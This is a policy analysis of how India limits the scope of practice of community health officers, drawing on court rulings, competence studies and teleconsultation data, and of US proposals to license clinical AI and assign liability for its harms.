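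The guidelines are inconsistent about List A refills, which one table allows only by video and the annex allows by any means. A more serious problem is that a hub doctor who has never met the woman can't offer her a follow-up consultation, so on a strict reading that doctor couldn't even renew her amlodipine. A separate clause on consultations through health workers may solve this, since it lets doctors prescribe whatever other guidelines allow for that type of worker, but it doesn't specify which medicines those are.

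### Assam's attempt at a limited licence

Some states have tried to write a limited scope of practice into their own laws. In 2004 Assam passed an Act to register people with a three-year diploma in medicine and rural health care. It allowed them to practise only in rural areas, treat only certain diseases and prescribe only certain medicines. The Indian Medical Association's state branch challenged the Act in 2005, but no court suspended it while the case went on, and about 400 students earned the diploma.

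The Gauhati High Court struck down the Act in 2014. The judges thought it "bizarre" to limit practitioners to rural areas and particular diseases, and considered the restrictions unworkable. Some of the students appealed to the Supreme Court.

The diploma holders argued that they handled only basic illnesses and that doctors with full degrees prefer not to work in villages. They also argued that national law required permission only for courses leading to a recognised medical qualification, and that theirs didn't claim to lead to one. The Medical Association replied that graduates of the course would be ill-equipped and a risk to patients. It argued that rural people would get substandard care while city residents got proper doctors. It counted more than 2,244 fully qualified doctors already working in rural Assam and wanted the state to make up any shortfall by lawful means.

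The Supreme Court agreed with the High Court that the Act was void, but mainly because a state had passed it. Justice Nagarathna (2023), in *Baharul Islam & Ors. versus The Indian Medical Association and Ors*, held that Parliament had set national standards for education in modern medicine, and that a state has no power to make a law that conflicts with them. The court also thought the diploma holders were underqualified to do work similar to a doctor's and that letting them do it could be dangerous, according to SCC Online's *Rural health practitioners are not medical practitioners*.

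The diploma holders kept a legal role under a second Act, which Assam passed in 2015. It registered them as community health professionals and, according to the WHO brief, limited them to assisting doctors. They challenged this Act too, but the court upheld it because the national law then in force didn't deal with such workers. Nagarathna made no finding on whether the 2015 Act conflicts with the 2019 Act, which contains section 32.

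The ruling leaves room for limited scopes of practice. Nagarathna accepted that different levels of care may need different qualifications, and left the choice to the expert bodies Parliament has set up, as long as the result doesn't discriminate against rural people. A similar workforce survived in Chhattisgarh. A 2008 government order there lists the drugs that rural medical assistants may prescribe independently and the procedures they may perform. They must refer any patient who hasn't visibly improved after five to seven days. In 2020, after a 20-year legal dispute, the state's High Court recognised their four-year course as valid, although by then the state had been forced to stop offering it.

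### Maharashtra's homeopaths

The same dispute resumed in 2026 over homeopaths, whose original training is in a different kind of medicine. In 2014 Maharashtra amended two state laws to let them prescribe modern medicines for basic ailments after a one-year certificate in pharmacology, but the policy was then inactive for years. Srivastava reports in *MMC Committee Begins SOP Drafting For Registration Of CCMP-Qualified Homeopathy Doctors* that the Bombay High Court directed the authorities in September 2025 to write a clear framework for registering these practitioners and governing their work.

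The state's medical council granted the first conditional registration on 4 August 2026. Resident doctors went on strike and hospitals closed their outpatient departments. On 6 August the High Court took up the strike on its own initiative, and the Indian Medical Association withdrew its call for a 24-hour national strike, according to Benwal (2026), in *Think About Mankind*. The state halted registrations on 18 August but soon reversed the decision, and the council had resumed them by 24 August.

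The state argues that rural areas lack doctors and that the scheme doesn't treat homeopaths as equal to them. Pillai, in *A Right to Prescribe Battle in Maharashtra*, adds that a homeopathy degree takes about five years and includes subjects such as anatomy. Dwivedi (2026) reports in *Two Systems, One Patient* that the doctors' associations argue a one-year course can't match a doctor's clinical education. Doctors also fear for their livelihoods. Pillai raises the further objections that registration may make homeopathy look scientific when its remedies are little more than sugar pills, and that homeopaths can also get the certificate in cities, where there is no shortage of doctors. The second objection seems especially strong because it undercuts the main reason for the policy.

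According to the Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Questions IMA's Locus To Challenge Maharashtra Law*, the Medical Association contends in court that the state had no authority to make the 2014 amendments. The state's lawyer replied that the association hadn't shown any legal injury and so couldn't bring the case, and that the homeopaths are on a separate state register. The Assam case was also about the state's authority, and the ruling there helps the doctors, though Assam's second Act survived partly because it created a separate category of worker.

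In *Maharashtra*, Srivastava quotes the president of a practitioners' association, who says that more than 800 homeopaths had provisional registration by 2 December. Their certificates are valid until 25 May 2027, subject to the outcome of two court petitions and the recommendations of a committee that has yet to advise on the homeopaths' scope of practice. In August the first homeopath to register couldn't yet prescribe, because the guidelines weren't ready. The association's president maintains that all those registered may now practise, since no court has stopped them. Maharashtra has registered these homeopaths without deciding what they may do, whereas community health officers have detailed instructions but no matching licence.

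### When guidance runs ahead of the law

Programme guidance sets most of an officer's scope. The law reserves prescribing for doctors, exempts a short list of medicines and regulates teleconsultation, but the blood pressure thresholds, the referral categories and the 12 service packages come from ministry documents. This makes the scope easy to adjust, since the ministry can change a threshold without going to Parliament.

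It also puts officers at legal risk. The Act's penalty for practising medicine without registration is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 rupees, or both. The authorities seem unlikely to prosecute an officer for following the ministry's own instructions, but those instructions can't make the officer a lawful prescriber. Assam's students faced a similar risk when they trained for a profession that the courts later abolished.

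Patients also lose some protection. A regulator can suspend a licence after a complaint, but the officer's wider role is not licensed. The employer has the main control over that role, and it also wants the centres to treat more patients and refer fewer.

For AI agents, then, India is a working example of delegation and a largely untested example of licensing. A company that sets an agent's permissions is in much the same position as the health department. It can narrow what the agent does, but it can't authorise an act that the law reserves for a licensed person. The 2020 telemedicine guidelines apply this limit directly to AI by barring AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing. AI may help a doctor with diagnosis or treatment, but the doctor must deliver the prescription or advice directly to the patient. An officer may reinforce the doctor's advice and counsel the patient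 about treatment, so under the 2020 guidelines, software couldn't fully replace the officer even with a doctor on the line.

Under the same guidelines, the medical regulator can change the drug lists itself, but amending the guidelines needs the central government's approval. A law on AI agents could similarly combine legal force with flexibility by fixing the tiers (levels of permission, from acting alone to being forbidden to act) and letting a regulator revise which actions belong in each. The regulator would still have to draft its lists carefully. Telangana Today (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee was "taken aback" to find that the National Medical Commission had issued crucial regulations without having the law ministry check them. If regulations under section 32 ever appear, doctors' associations will probably look for that kind of flaw.

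## How well the Indian rules work in practice

India posted tens of thousands of officers before the legal rules for them were complete, so there is some evidence of how they perform. The evidence supports the first premise, that a bounded scope lets a less trained provider work safely, only for some illnesses. There is less evidence on the third premise, that someone above the provider has the time and skill to take the harder cases, and it is less encouraging.

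### What officers knew in Chhattisgarh

Garg, Tripathi and colleagues (2022) describe *Assessing competence of mid-level providers delivering primary health care in India* as the first study of the officers' clinical competence. Between October 2020 and February 2021, they compared officers in Chhattisgarh, one of India's poorest states, with the two groups that already provided primary care there: medical officers and the state's rural medical assistants.

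The researchers listed everyone who had worked in primary care for at least six months and picked names at regular intervals from the list. They assessed 132 officers, 129 assistants and 50 doctors. The officers were mostly women in their twenties and averaged less than a year in primary care, compared with about nine years for the assistants and three for the doctors.

The test used clinical vignettes, which are simulated consultations. An interviewer plays the patient and opens with a complaint, such as "I am a 30-year-old woman with fever". The provider asks questions and names the examinations and tests they want, and the interviewer gives a scripted answer to each relevant request. The provider then states a diagnosis, a prescription and a plan for follow-up. Experts divided the 100 marks for each vignette according to how much each step matters to good care. Every provider gets the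 same cases, so scores don't depend on how sick a provider's own patients are.

Officers averaged 50.1 per cent, assistants 63.1 and doctors 68.1. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, experience and location. It varied a great deal between the ten illnesses:

| Illness | Officers (%) | Assistants (%) | Doctors (%) | Doctors' lead over officers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
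| Hypertension | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 4.2 |
| Malaria | 65.9 | 76.5 | 81.1 | 15.2 |
| Diabetes | 63.8 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 8.2 |
| Pneumonia | 50.7 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 13.8 |
| Sickle cell disease | 49.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 | 19.7 |
| Scabies | 48.9 | 72.0 | 82.4 | 33.5 |
| Pesticide poisoning | 48.7 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Diarrhoea with severe dehydration | 39.4 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 12.0 |
| Pre-eclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy) | 35.4 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 19.5 |
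| Vaginal thrush | 31.1 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 29.5 |

Officers did best on hypertension, malaria and diabetes. About 80 per cent of their prescriptions for hypertension and diabetes were correct, and about two-thirds of those for malaria and pneumonia. Garg and colleagues don't find this surprising, because both the six-month course and the health department's monitoring focus most on chronic diseases. Officers averaged less than half marks on the other six illnesses, although their averages for scabies, poisoning and sickle cell disease were only just below half.

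### Where competence and scope part ways

The officers' scope doesn't follow these scores closely. The 2018 guidelines leave scabies to the village centre, though the doctors' lead is largest for that illness. Starting or changing drugs for hypertension is the doctor's job, though the doctors' lead there is only four points. A scope based on this table alone would have the officer phone a doctor about scabies and treat hypertension unaided.

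There are decent reasons not to do that. The wrong blood pressure drug can harm a patient who also has kidney disease, whereas a mistake over scabies is seldom dangerous. One simulated patient also can't represent all the combinations of conditions seen in a clinic. Even on the officers' best subjects, about one prescription in five was wrong, so at that rate an officer who started 50 people on tablets would make about ten mistakes. Still, the scabies result is a problem for the first premise, because a scope can list a task as simple even if the provider isn't good at it.

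Officers scored badly on pre-eclampsia, severe dehydration and poisoning, but the rules tell them to refer emergencies and high-risk cases, so they need to recognise an emergency but don't need to know the full treatment. Averaged over all ten illnesses, officers got 65 per cent of the marks for diagnosis, against 83 per cent for doctors. The published scores don't separate referral from the rest of the treatment and follow-up, so an officer with 35 marks for pre-eclampsia might have sent the woman straight to hospital or sent her home. Only sending her home would be a failure of the scope.

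Doctors also did poorly on two of these emergencies, scoring 51 per cent on severe dehydration, slightly below the rural medical assistants, and 55 per cent on pre-eclampsia. The third premise holds only if somebody has the skill as well as the time, and for these two cases the doctor at the primary health centre may not know much more than the officer. Specialists at a district hospital might do much better, but the study didn't test them. This supports the guidelines' practice of sending some patients, such as women with high-risk pregnancies, past the nearest doctor to a larger hospital.

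### What a vignette leaves out

A vignette measures what a provider knows and how they reason. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that providers may act differently with real patients, and that the test doesn't cover practical skills. An officer who remembers to ask for a blood pressure reading gets the mark whether or not they can take one accurately. In a crowded clinic, the same officer might not check blood pressure at all. Vignettes could also underestimate how well officers do in practice, because an officer can see that a severely dehydrated child is ill but gets no such visual cue from an interviewer.

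The study also didn't follow any patients, so it can't establish that officers are safe. The scores are about six years old and come from officers who were new to the job. India has since started more in-service training, so today's officers may well do better.

Garg and colleagues conclude that the results "bode well" for the officers. An average of 50 per cent looks poor if the alternative is a doctor, but Garg and colleagues point out that India has no prospect of putting a doctor in every village soon, and that before the centres opened, the nearest source of treatment for many villagers was an unqualified practitioner. The officers could be a large improvement on unqualified practitioners, though the study didn't test any. The researchers also warn against confining officers to screening and referral, since patients would then have to travel long distances with no certainty of getting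 care.

Even knowledgeable officers can do less than the rules allow when their centres lack staff or supplies. Dev and Ruikar (2025), in *Assessment of the Functioning of Health and Wellness Centers in Kurud Block*, visited 20 centres, half of those in the block, which is in Chhattisgarh. They found a 41.2 per cent shortfall of officers, and no centre had the full set of essential equipment and medicines. These findings come from a single block, so they can't be taken as representative of India.

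### The doctor at the other end of the line

eSanjeevani, the government's teleconsultation platform, is the main source of figures on the third premise. Sood, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption and utilization of India's eSanjeevani national telemedicine service*, analysed its records from November 2019 to September 2023. They work for the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, the government body that built and runs the platform, and for Intelehealth, a telemedicine organisation. They used totals supplied by the centre and had no access to individual consultations.

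The platform handled more than 163 million consultations in that period. In over 93 per cent of them, an officer or other health worker was with the patient, and in the rest, patients called a doctor directly. By November 2024 the total had passed 276 million. In 2022, 78 per cent of the registered centres were using the platform, ranging from 99 per cent in Telangana to 7 per cent in Nagaland.

The doctor who answers is often not the officer's supervisor. According to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, officers connect patients to doctors and specialists at hubs in larger hospitals. A hub can offer more expertise than a primary health centre, but its doctor may never have seen the patient, in which case the telemedicine guidelines give the doctor less freedom to prescribe.

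The average conversation between doctor and patient lasted about one minute and 15 seconds. The telemedicine guidelines expect the doctor to confirm the patient's identity and consent, judge whether the information is adequate, and decide whether somebody has to examine the patient in person. That is a lot to do in 75 seconds, although the figure leaves out the time a doctor spends reading records or writing up the case, and the officer has usually taken the history already. ICTworks, a blog on technology in development, argues that a brief call is appropriate for a refill or routine follow-up, and that clinical appropriateness is a better test of quality than length. This is a fair point about refills, but Sood and colleagues had no breakdown by type of case, so their data don't show how long doctors spend on the harder ones.

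Total workload doesn't obviously explain the short calls. By September 2023, 29,114 doctors had given at least one consultation within a year. The platform then handled about 113 million more consultations in roughly 14 months. If the same number of doctors had shared these equally, each would have taken about 11 per working day, which amounts to less than 15 minutes of conversation a day. But some doctors surely answer far more than others, and many also have their own patients waiting. An officer can therefore be left waiting even when the health system has enough doctors in total.

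How long officers wait for a doctor is unclear. Sood and colleagues list long waits and doctors' limited availability for live calls among the platform's problems, but they had no data on waiting times. Their source for the waits is an interview study of how older people seek care and use technology, which is weak support for a claim about Indian clinics.

The doctor also depends on what the officer notices. *Telemedicine as a "digital umbilical" for maternal and reproductive healthcare*, a study from rural West Bengal, calls officers the "indispensable physical interface" and reports that they usually register the woman, take her history and vital signs, and enter these in the state's portal before the call.

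In the Chhattisgarh vignettes, history-taking and examination were among the officers' weakest stages, at 48 and 43 per cent. In a teleconsultation, the remote doctor takes over diagnosis, which was the officers' best stage, but still relies on their observations. If an officer doesn't think to test a pregnant woman's urine for protein, a doctor with 75 seconds may not think to ask for the test.

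### AI support for the doctor

eSanjeevani has included an AI decision support system since March 2023. According to Wadhwani AI, its developer, the system uses a structured patient form to suggest possible diagnoses and treatments to the doctor, who makes the decision. It covers 31 differential diagnoses (lists of illnesses that could explain the same symptoms). The preprint *AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani* explains that an Indian system was built because most Western ones don't fit the country's conditions, so health workers and patients are slow to adopt them.

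Wadhwani AI reports more than 234 million teleconsultations, and IMPRI's *eSanjeevani*, an overview from an Indian policy institute, says the system has supported over 282 million. These figures measure reach, so they count a consultation in which the doctor ignored the system's suggestions the same as one in which a suggestion prevented a mistake. Judging the system would require knowing how often its suggestions were right, how often doctors changed their minds after seeing them, and whether those changes were improvements.

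*Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS)*, a 2026 paper about a separate tool for rural Rajasthan, is less positive about eSanjeevani. It lists three limits on the quality of the platform's consultations: the mental load on doctors with many patients, the lack of physical examination, and the absence of real-time decision support. The last appears to conflict with Wadhwani AI's account. The paper gives the platform's total as over 150 million consultations, so its description may predate much of the AI system's use.

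Better software could ease the doctor's mental load, and a well-designed form could prompt the officer to ask a question they would otherwise forget. But the AI works from the information on that form, so, like the doctor, it can't feel an abdomen or notice that a patient is confused.

### Too many calls, and too few

An officer can keep a case that should be escalated, or escalate one the officer should have handled. The platform's totals don't show how often either mistake happens, but they contain some signs of both.

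In calls from the centres between March and September 2023, the diagnoses doctors recorded most often were colds (about 4.2 million), fevers (3.6 million) and headaches (2.9 million). One patient may be counted under several diagnoses. The guidelines let officers treat common colds and fevers without a doctor, so officers appear to be asking doctors about many cases they could handle themselves.

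Some of those calls may be sensible. A fever can be the start of something serious, and an officer may recognise that without being able to diagnose it. Officers also have a legal reason to call, because a doctor's prescription lets them hand out an antibiotic that they have no clear authority to give by themselves. Other calls may have little to do with patients. IMPRI relays reports that health workers logged consultations with no patient present to meet targets. The account is second-hand, but counting calls could plausibly lead to this.

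How often officers call a doctor also differs widely between states. Centres in Andhra Pradesh made about 4,400 calls each up to September 2023, while those in Uttar Pradesh made about 1,000. The states joined at different times and differ in staffing and connections, which may account for much of the gap. Even so, villagers in one state probably aren't four times as likely to need a doctor. The number of calls seems to depend heavily on local management as well as on the national rules.

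For chronic disease, by contrast, the centres seem to make far too few calls to doctors. In the same seven months of 2023, some 109,000 centres made about 271,000 calls for hypertension and 327,000 for diabetes, or two or three per centre for each disease. Yet WHO estimates that about 500 adults around each centre have hypertension, and the rules require a doctor whenever a patient's blood pressure stays high despite treatment.

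Officers may be phoning their own medical officer instead of using the platform, many patients probably go to the primary health centre in person, and most people with high blood pressure don't know they have it. These explanations might account for the whole difference. If they don't, officers are refilling tablets for patients whose blood pressure remains too high. The platform's records can't distinguish these two possibilities, because they didn't reliably track individual patients during this period.

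The same gap affects referrals. Sood and colleagues couldn't assess whether patients whom doctors referred for in-person care received it, or whether patients completed treatment that began with a call. An officer can follow the rules by referring a patient correctly, but the referral doesn't help if the patient never makes the journey. Without the doctor's note afterwards, the officer never learns whether the referral was necessary and has little chance to get better at judging the next one.

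There is limited evidence on patient outcomes from Jharkhand, a state in eastern India. Sood and colleagues cite a report by Intelehealth and a partner organisation on the period from May 2021 to March 2022, when monthly consultations there rose from 50 to more than 50,000. In a survey, 88 per cent of patients could get their medicines at the centre, and 96.5 per cent of those who received a prescription or advice followed it. Afterwards, 60 per cent said they had fully recovered and 25 per cent said they had partly recovered. The medicine figure is encouraging, especially compared with the bare shelves in Kurud. The recovery figures are harder to interpret, because most people with a cold recover whether or not they see a doctor. Intelehealth's role in both the report and the later analysis is another reason for caution.

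The design of the Chhattisgarh study offers a clue about whether officers go beyond their scope. It tested officers on prescribing for hypertension and diabetes, although they have no legal right to start those drugs. Researchers who advise the state's health department therefore thought such prescribing was reasonable to test, though this doesn't prove that officers do it in their clinics. Garg and colleagues also want officers to treat a large share of their patients and refer mainly complicated cases, which would be difficult without some prescribing.

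### An order and a strike in 2026

In an order of 29 October 2026, Maharashtra responded to uneven use of teleconsultation by making regular use of eSanjeevani mandatory at the centres (Srivastava, *Maharashtra Govt Expands OPD Services At Ayushman Arogya Mandirs*). Medical officers must review the centres' work every day, including attendance, teleconsultations and referrals. Officials at the next two levels will review it weekly and monthly.

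The daily review could help doctors spot problems. A doctor comparing figures for six centres might notice that one officer hasn't referred anybody for a month, or that another refers nearly everyone. But the review also adds work for doctors who may already lack time, since the 2018 guidelines asked them only for a monthly visit. Requiring regular use of the platform could also lead to more calls about colds. Whether the order improves care will depend on whether doctors look at which patients the officers called about or only at how many.

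In Uttar Pradesh the difficulty was a lack of officers. During a strike in October 2026, the state put auxiliary nurse-midwives in charge of the village centres to keep services and medicine supplies going, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. These workers have less clinical training than the officers they usually work under.

Keeping the clinics open was probably better for most patients than closing them, because a closed clinic can't give patients their monthly tablets. The safe way to keep them open would be to give workers with less training a narrower scope, as WHO does in its leaflet by having them refer every patient with a high reading. That would send more patients to the doctors during the strike, so it would only work if the doctors had time to see them.

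## Proposals to license medical AI, and who would answer for it

A community health officer in an Indian village centre holds a nurse's registration in their own name, so a patient who is harmed can complain about a named person, whom the nursing council can strike off. Medical AI has no obvious licence holder, because one company may have built the underlying model, another may have turned it into an app, and a hospital may have decided where to use it.

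US proposals differ on what to license. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation, would authorise individual clinical functions of an AI system. Two groups of academics would license the whole system, and the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would license the company that runs it. This choice determines who can lose the right to practise and strongly affects who pays when the AI harms a patient.

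### Licensing a function

In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, resolved that treating physicians should direct the use of AI tools. According to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), the resolution also required the association to study how regulators might license autonomous AI and how that would affect the profession. In another policy from the same meeting, the AMA described AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

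On 13 October the AMA published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. Under the framework, an AI system gets clinical authority only if evidence supports it, and keeps that authority only if it performs well. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework contains four questions, which cover the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them and who is accountable for its actions.

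The AMA calls this "licensure", but in a narrow sense. Azra Bihorac's essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points to a footnote that defines the word as authorisation "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not as a licence to practise medicine. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announced a policy in November that bars AI from holding a physician's licence.

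Under this approach, a regulator might authorise a system to renew blood pressure tablets for adults whose readings are on target, but not to start the tablets or change the dose. This resembles the Indian officer's scope, which is also a list of tasks with conditions attached. The practical advantage is that a trial of refills gives good evidence of how the system handles refills, and the regulator doesn't have to guess from it how the system would handle chest pain.

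India's rules for community health officers have the same weakness. An officer who treats a sore knee with diclofenac can harm a patient who also has kidney disease. A regulator could miss the same mistake in an AI system if it tested the system on knee pain and kidney disease separately.

The October framework is also in tension with the June policies. If a physician has to direct every use of AI, AI can take on clinical functions only where there is a physician to direct it, so the places with the worst shortages gain the least. The AMA could reply that patients there deserve the same protection as everyone else, but it also represents the physicians with whom an autonomous AI would compete.

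### Licensing a system

Bressman and colleagues would license the AI system itself, much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. (One of them, Carmel Shachar, also co-wrote the earlier proposal to treat AI products like nurse practitioners.) They compare today's worries about generative AI, such as invented facts and performance that drifts over time, with the late 19th century, when quack remedies circulated and clinicians' training varied widely. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out their scheme, which runs roughly in this order:

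1. **Examinations.** The system takes an AI version of the national board examinations, which test it on competences defined in advance.
2. **"Residency".** It works under supervision in an accredited "implementation center", which would be a health system with expertise in AI.
3. **Scope of practice.** The licence lists the functions the system may perform, such as interpreting images, along with the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy. Each function comes with guidance on how a clinician should oversee it.
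4. **Local privileges.** A hospital's AI committee decides which of the licensed functions to allow there. It monitors quality and can withdraw a privilege or switch the model off.
5. **Annual retesting.** The system retakes updated tests for every competence, and the board reviews its clinical results.
6. **Discipline.** A digital board handles complaints. It can put a system on probation, demand a patch or extra guardrails, and suspend or revoke the licence. A public database lists the models it has disciplined.

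Liability depends on the type of licence. The supervising clinician and the institution are liable if the licence is restricted or the function is high-risk. Bressman and colleagues envisage more autonomy for lower-risk functions, and the developer becomes liable as autonomy rises.

The principle is sensible, because whoever can stop a mistake should have a reason to do so. But it makes the developer liable mainly for mistakes that tend to be less serious, while clinicians and hospitals are liable for the worst ones. It would also give a developer a reason to keep its product nominally supervised, even if the supervisor has no time to check anything. On India's teleconsultation platform, doctors spend about 75 seconds talking to each patient. A US clinician with that little time per case would be liable for errors they had little chance of preventing.

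Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a new federal board run the scheme. The FDA could keep assessing systems before release, so that developers would not have to apply separately in 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. In an editorial response, Rittenberg (2025) finds licensing more flexible than current regulation but thinks some central regulation will still be needed, because somebody has to assess each model's potential for harm before patients use it. Rittenberg also questions whether AI boards could develop the expertise that medical boards have, and considers liability unresolved.

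Annual retesting is harder to apply to a model than to a doctor, because a developer may replace the model several times a year, and any patch the board orders also changes it. Requiring a new test for every update would slow urgent repairs, but without one the licence may cover a version that nobody has tested.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) make a similar proposal in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, but tie the licence to a place as well as a system. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of an AI model providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The model must score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty boards. It then treats a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians review its cases.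 If it does well enough, it gets a renewable licence, lasting a year or two, for a defined scope in that setting. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe by itself.

Bergman argues that AI can't make up for tens of thousands of missing physicians if it only helps existing clinicians, because the supply of clinicians still limits how many patients they can see. On this view, capacity grows only if AI handles some of the care with little or no supervision.

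Yet the plan relies on clinicians to review cases during the supervised period and to take the patients the AI hands over. If the clinic has no physicians, someone elsewhere has to do both. The licence would need to specify who that is and how many patients they can accept. Otherwise, the scheme could fail on the third premise, as the Indian one sometimes seems to.

Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. The office's certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of scope, supervision and enforcement. Bressman also favours a central approach, and warns states experimenting with licences not to let developers set the terms.

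### Licensing a company

The Cicero Institute, founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for states. Version 2.0, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), came out in August. Version 2.1 followed on 25 September, and its main features, as Nonalgorithmic describes them, are the same.

The bill creates a new kind of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", which is a company or other legal entity. Whether a company needs a licence depends on how independently its AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is:

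| Patient's condition | AI gives information | AI advises | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | Licence, if people rely on it in place of clinical judgement | Licence | Licence |

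A company can apply for any entry in the table, including treating critical conditions without human supervision. Morrell and colleagues would instead have a physician review every decision in such cases. AI services licensed to act, with or without supervision, may also prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled substances such as opioids.

New licences are provisional, normally for two years. During that time the state may restrict the company to certain areas or conditions, limit its number of patients, or require doctors to review some of its cases. To get a full licence, the company must show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty. It can apply early if the results are clearly good enough.

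Some patients are exempt from the limits on area and numbers. With the patient's consent and a doctor's referral or attestation, the company may treat anybody in the state who has multiple chronic conditions, lives in an area short of health professionals or can't get a timely appointment. Under the Indian rules, a second chronic illness is a reason to involve the doctor, but Cicero treats it as a sign of need. Patients with several illnesses do need care badly, but a treatment that is safe for one illness may be dangerous for another, and the exemption would bring these patients into a trial early.

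The bill's automatic licence is temporary and conditional. The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if an ethics board has to review the research. If the state misses that deadline, the company gets a provisional licence once its responsible official swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. This licence lasts for 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first. Patients could still end up using a service that an overworked regulator was about to refuse. India has the opposite problem with section 32, under which nobody can get a licence because the regulator has not acted.

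Tightening the rules later would be hard, because new restrictions must meet requirements that don't apply to loosening a rule. Any general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, or six members. The governor appoints all nine and can dismiss them at any time. Four are health professionals, four are experts in fields such as technology, ethics or patient safety, and one represents the public. If the health professionals and the public member all wanted a restriction, they would still need another vote. The official in charge must also produce substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

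Cicero justifies the bill by arguing that established professions use regulation to keep competitors out. Bihorac replies in Nonalgorithmic that the bill's damages cap, two-thirds rule and insurance provisions serve AI companies just as plainly. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), a January memo for an earlier version of the bill, does list "legal certainty for investors" among the benefits.

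Both sides have money at stake, so the more useful question is whether a regulator who found a real danger could act on it. If the danger came from one company, the regulator could restrict or suspend its licence without the board's approval. A fault shared by many companies' products would be harder to deal with, because a general rule would need the six votes.

The bill may also conflict with federal law. It would let some services operate without FDA clearance by classing them as professional services rather than devices. But it wouldn't authorise anything federal law expressly prohibits, so the FDA might still treat such a service as an unapproved device. Courts struck down Assam's first Act for diploma holders because of a similar conflict between state and national standards.

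Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted a member's draft called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Its definitions, board and licence classes match Cicero's almost word for word. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if a task force and then ALEC's board approve it.

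Bihorac expects more licensing bills in the 2027 sessions. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 could allow FDA-approved AI to prescribe drugs, and an AMA resolution cites the Act as a reason for concern. Utah has already begun trials of AI prescribing.

### What a pass in an examination is worth

All these schemes require evidence, but they differ in how much weight they give examinations. Bressman and Bergman would both require an AI to pass examinations first. Cicero would let the state set the benchmarks, which could include clinical tests, rates of missed cases and false alarms, and results from real patients.

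Examinations let a regulator compare AI systems on the same questions, and a system that fails shouldn't treat patients. A pass is harder to interpret. When a medical student passes, examiners can assume many things they never tested, for example that the student would give much the same answer tomorrow and can tell a swollen ankle from a normal one. Those assumptions come from long experience of people and may not hold for software.

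Consistency matters in a clinic because patients with the same illness describe it in different words, and each of them needs the right answer. Examiners can't measure consistency by asking each question once. Suppose two systems both score 95 per cent. The first always misses the same questions and gets the rest right, while the second has an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each answer. If examiners asked every question in five different wordings and gave credit only for five correct answers, the first system would still score 95 per cent, but the second would score about 77.

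The predictable system is easier to license because once testers know which cases it gets wrong, the board can exclude those cases from the system's scope. The erratic system's mistakes could happen with any patient, so no scope could exclude them. Either someone would have to check all its work, or the board would have to accept one error in 20.

Regulators could therefore repeat questions in different words and give credit only for consistent answers. They should also not rely on an overall mark. The officers in Chhattisgarh averaged 50 per cent, but their scores ranged from 31 for thrush to 67 for hypertension. Bressman and colleagues would test each competence separately, which would expose such gaps better than a median score on a broad examination. Updating the tests every year also helps, since old questions may be in a model's training data.

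Neither change would do much to support the second premise, that the provider can tell which cases fall outside its scope. Most examination questions have an answer, so a candidate does best by always giving one. A system that always answers could get top marks and still be dangerous in a clinic, where it sometimes has to stop and call somebody. An examination for AI would need to include cases that the system ought to refuse, and deduct marks for confidently attempting them.

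A supervised period gives better evidence on this, but rare mistakes take a very long time to show up. Suppose reviewers check 300 cases and find no serious error. A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of error-free cases, so they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 100. To get below one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 cases without a serious error, which would take six years at a clinic that sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year. Cicero's bill allows limits on patient numbers during the provisional period, which protect patients but also slow the collection of this evidence.

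Pooling cases from many hospitals would be faster but might not show how the system performs in any one of them. Bergman considers local testing non-negotiable, citing the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool meant to warn hospitals of a life-threatening response to infection. The vendor's good results didn't guarantee good results with a particular hospital's patients.

### Who pays, and whom the patient can name

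| What is licensed | Who pays for harm | Who or what faces discipline | Whom the patient can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function | Developer, health system and physician, each for what they controlled | The physician, through the medical board; the AI can lose its authority for the function | The treating physician |
| A system | Clinician and institution for restricted licences and high-risk functions; developer as autonomy rises | The AI system | The supervising clinician, or the developer if there isn't one |
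| A system in one clinic | The clinic carries much of the responsibility | The AI system, which may not get its licence renewed | The clinic |
| A company | The company and its insurer, with a cap on some damages during the provisional period | The company | The company and its responsible official |

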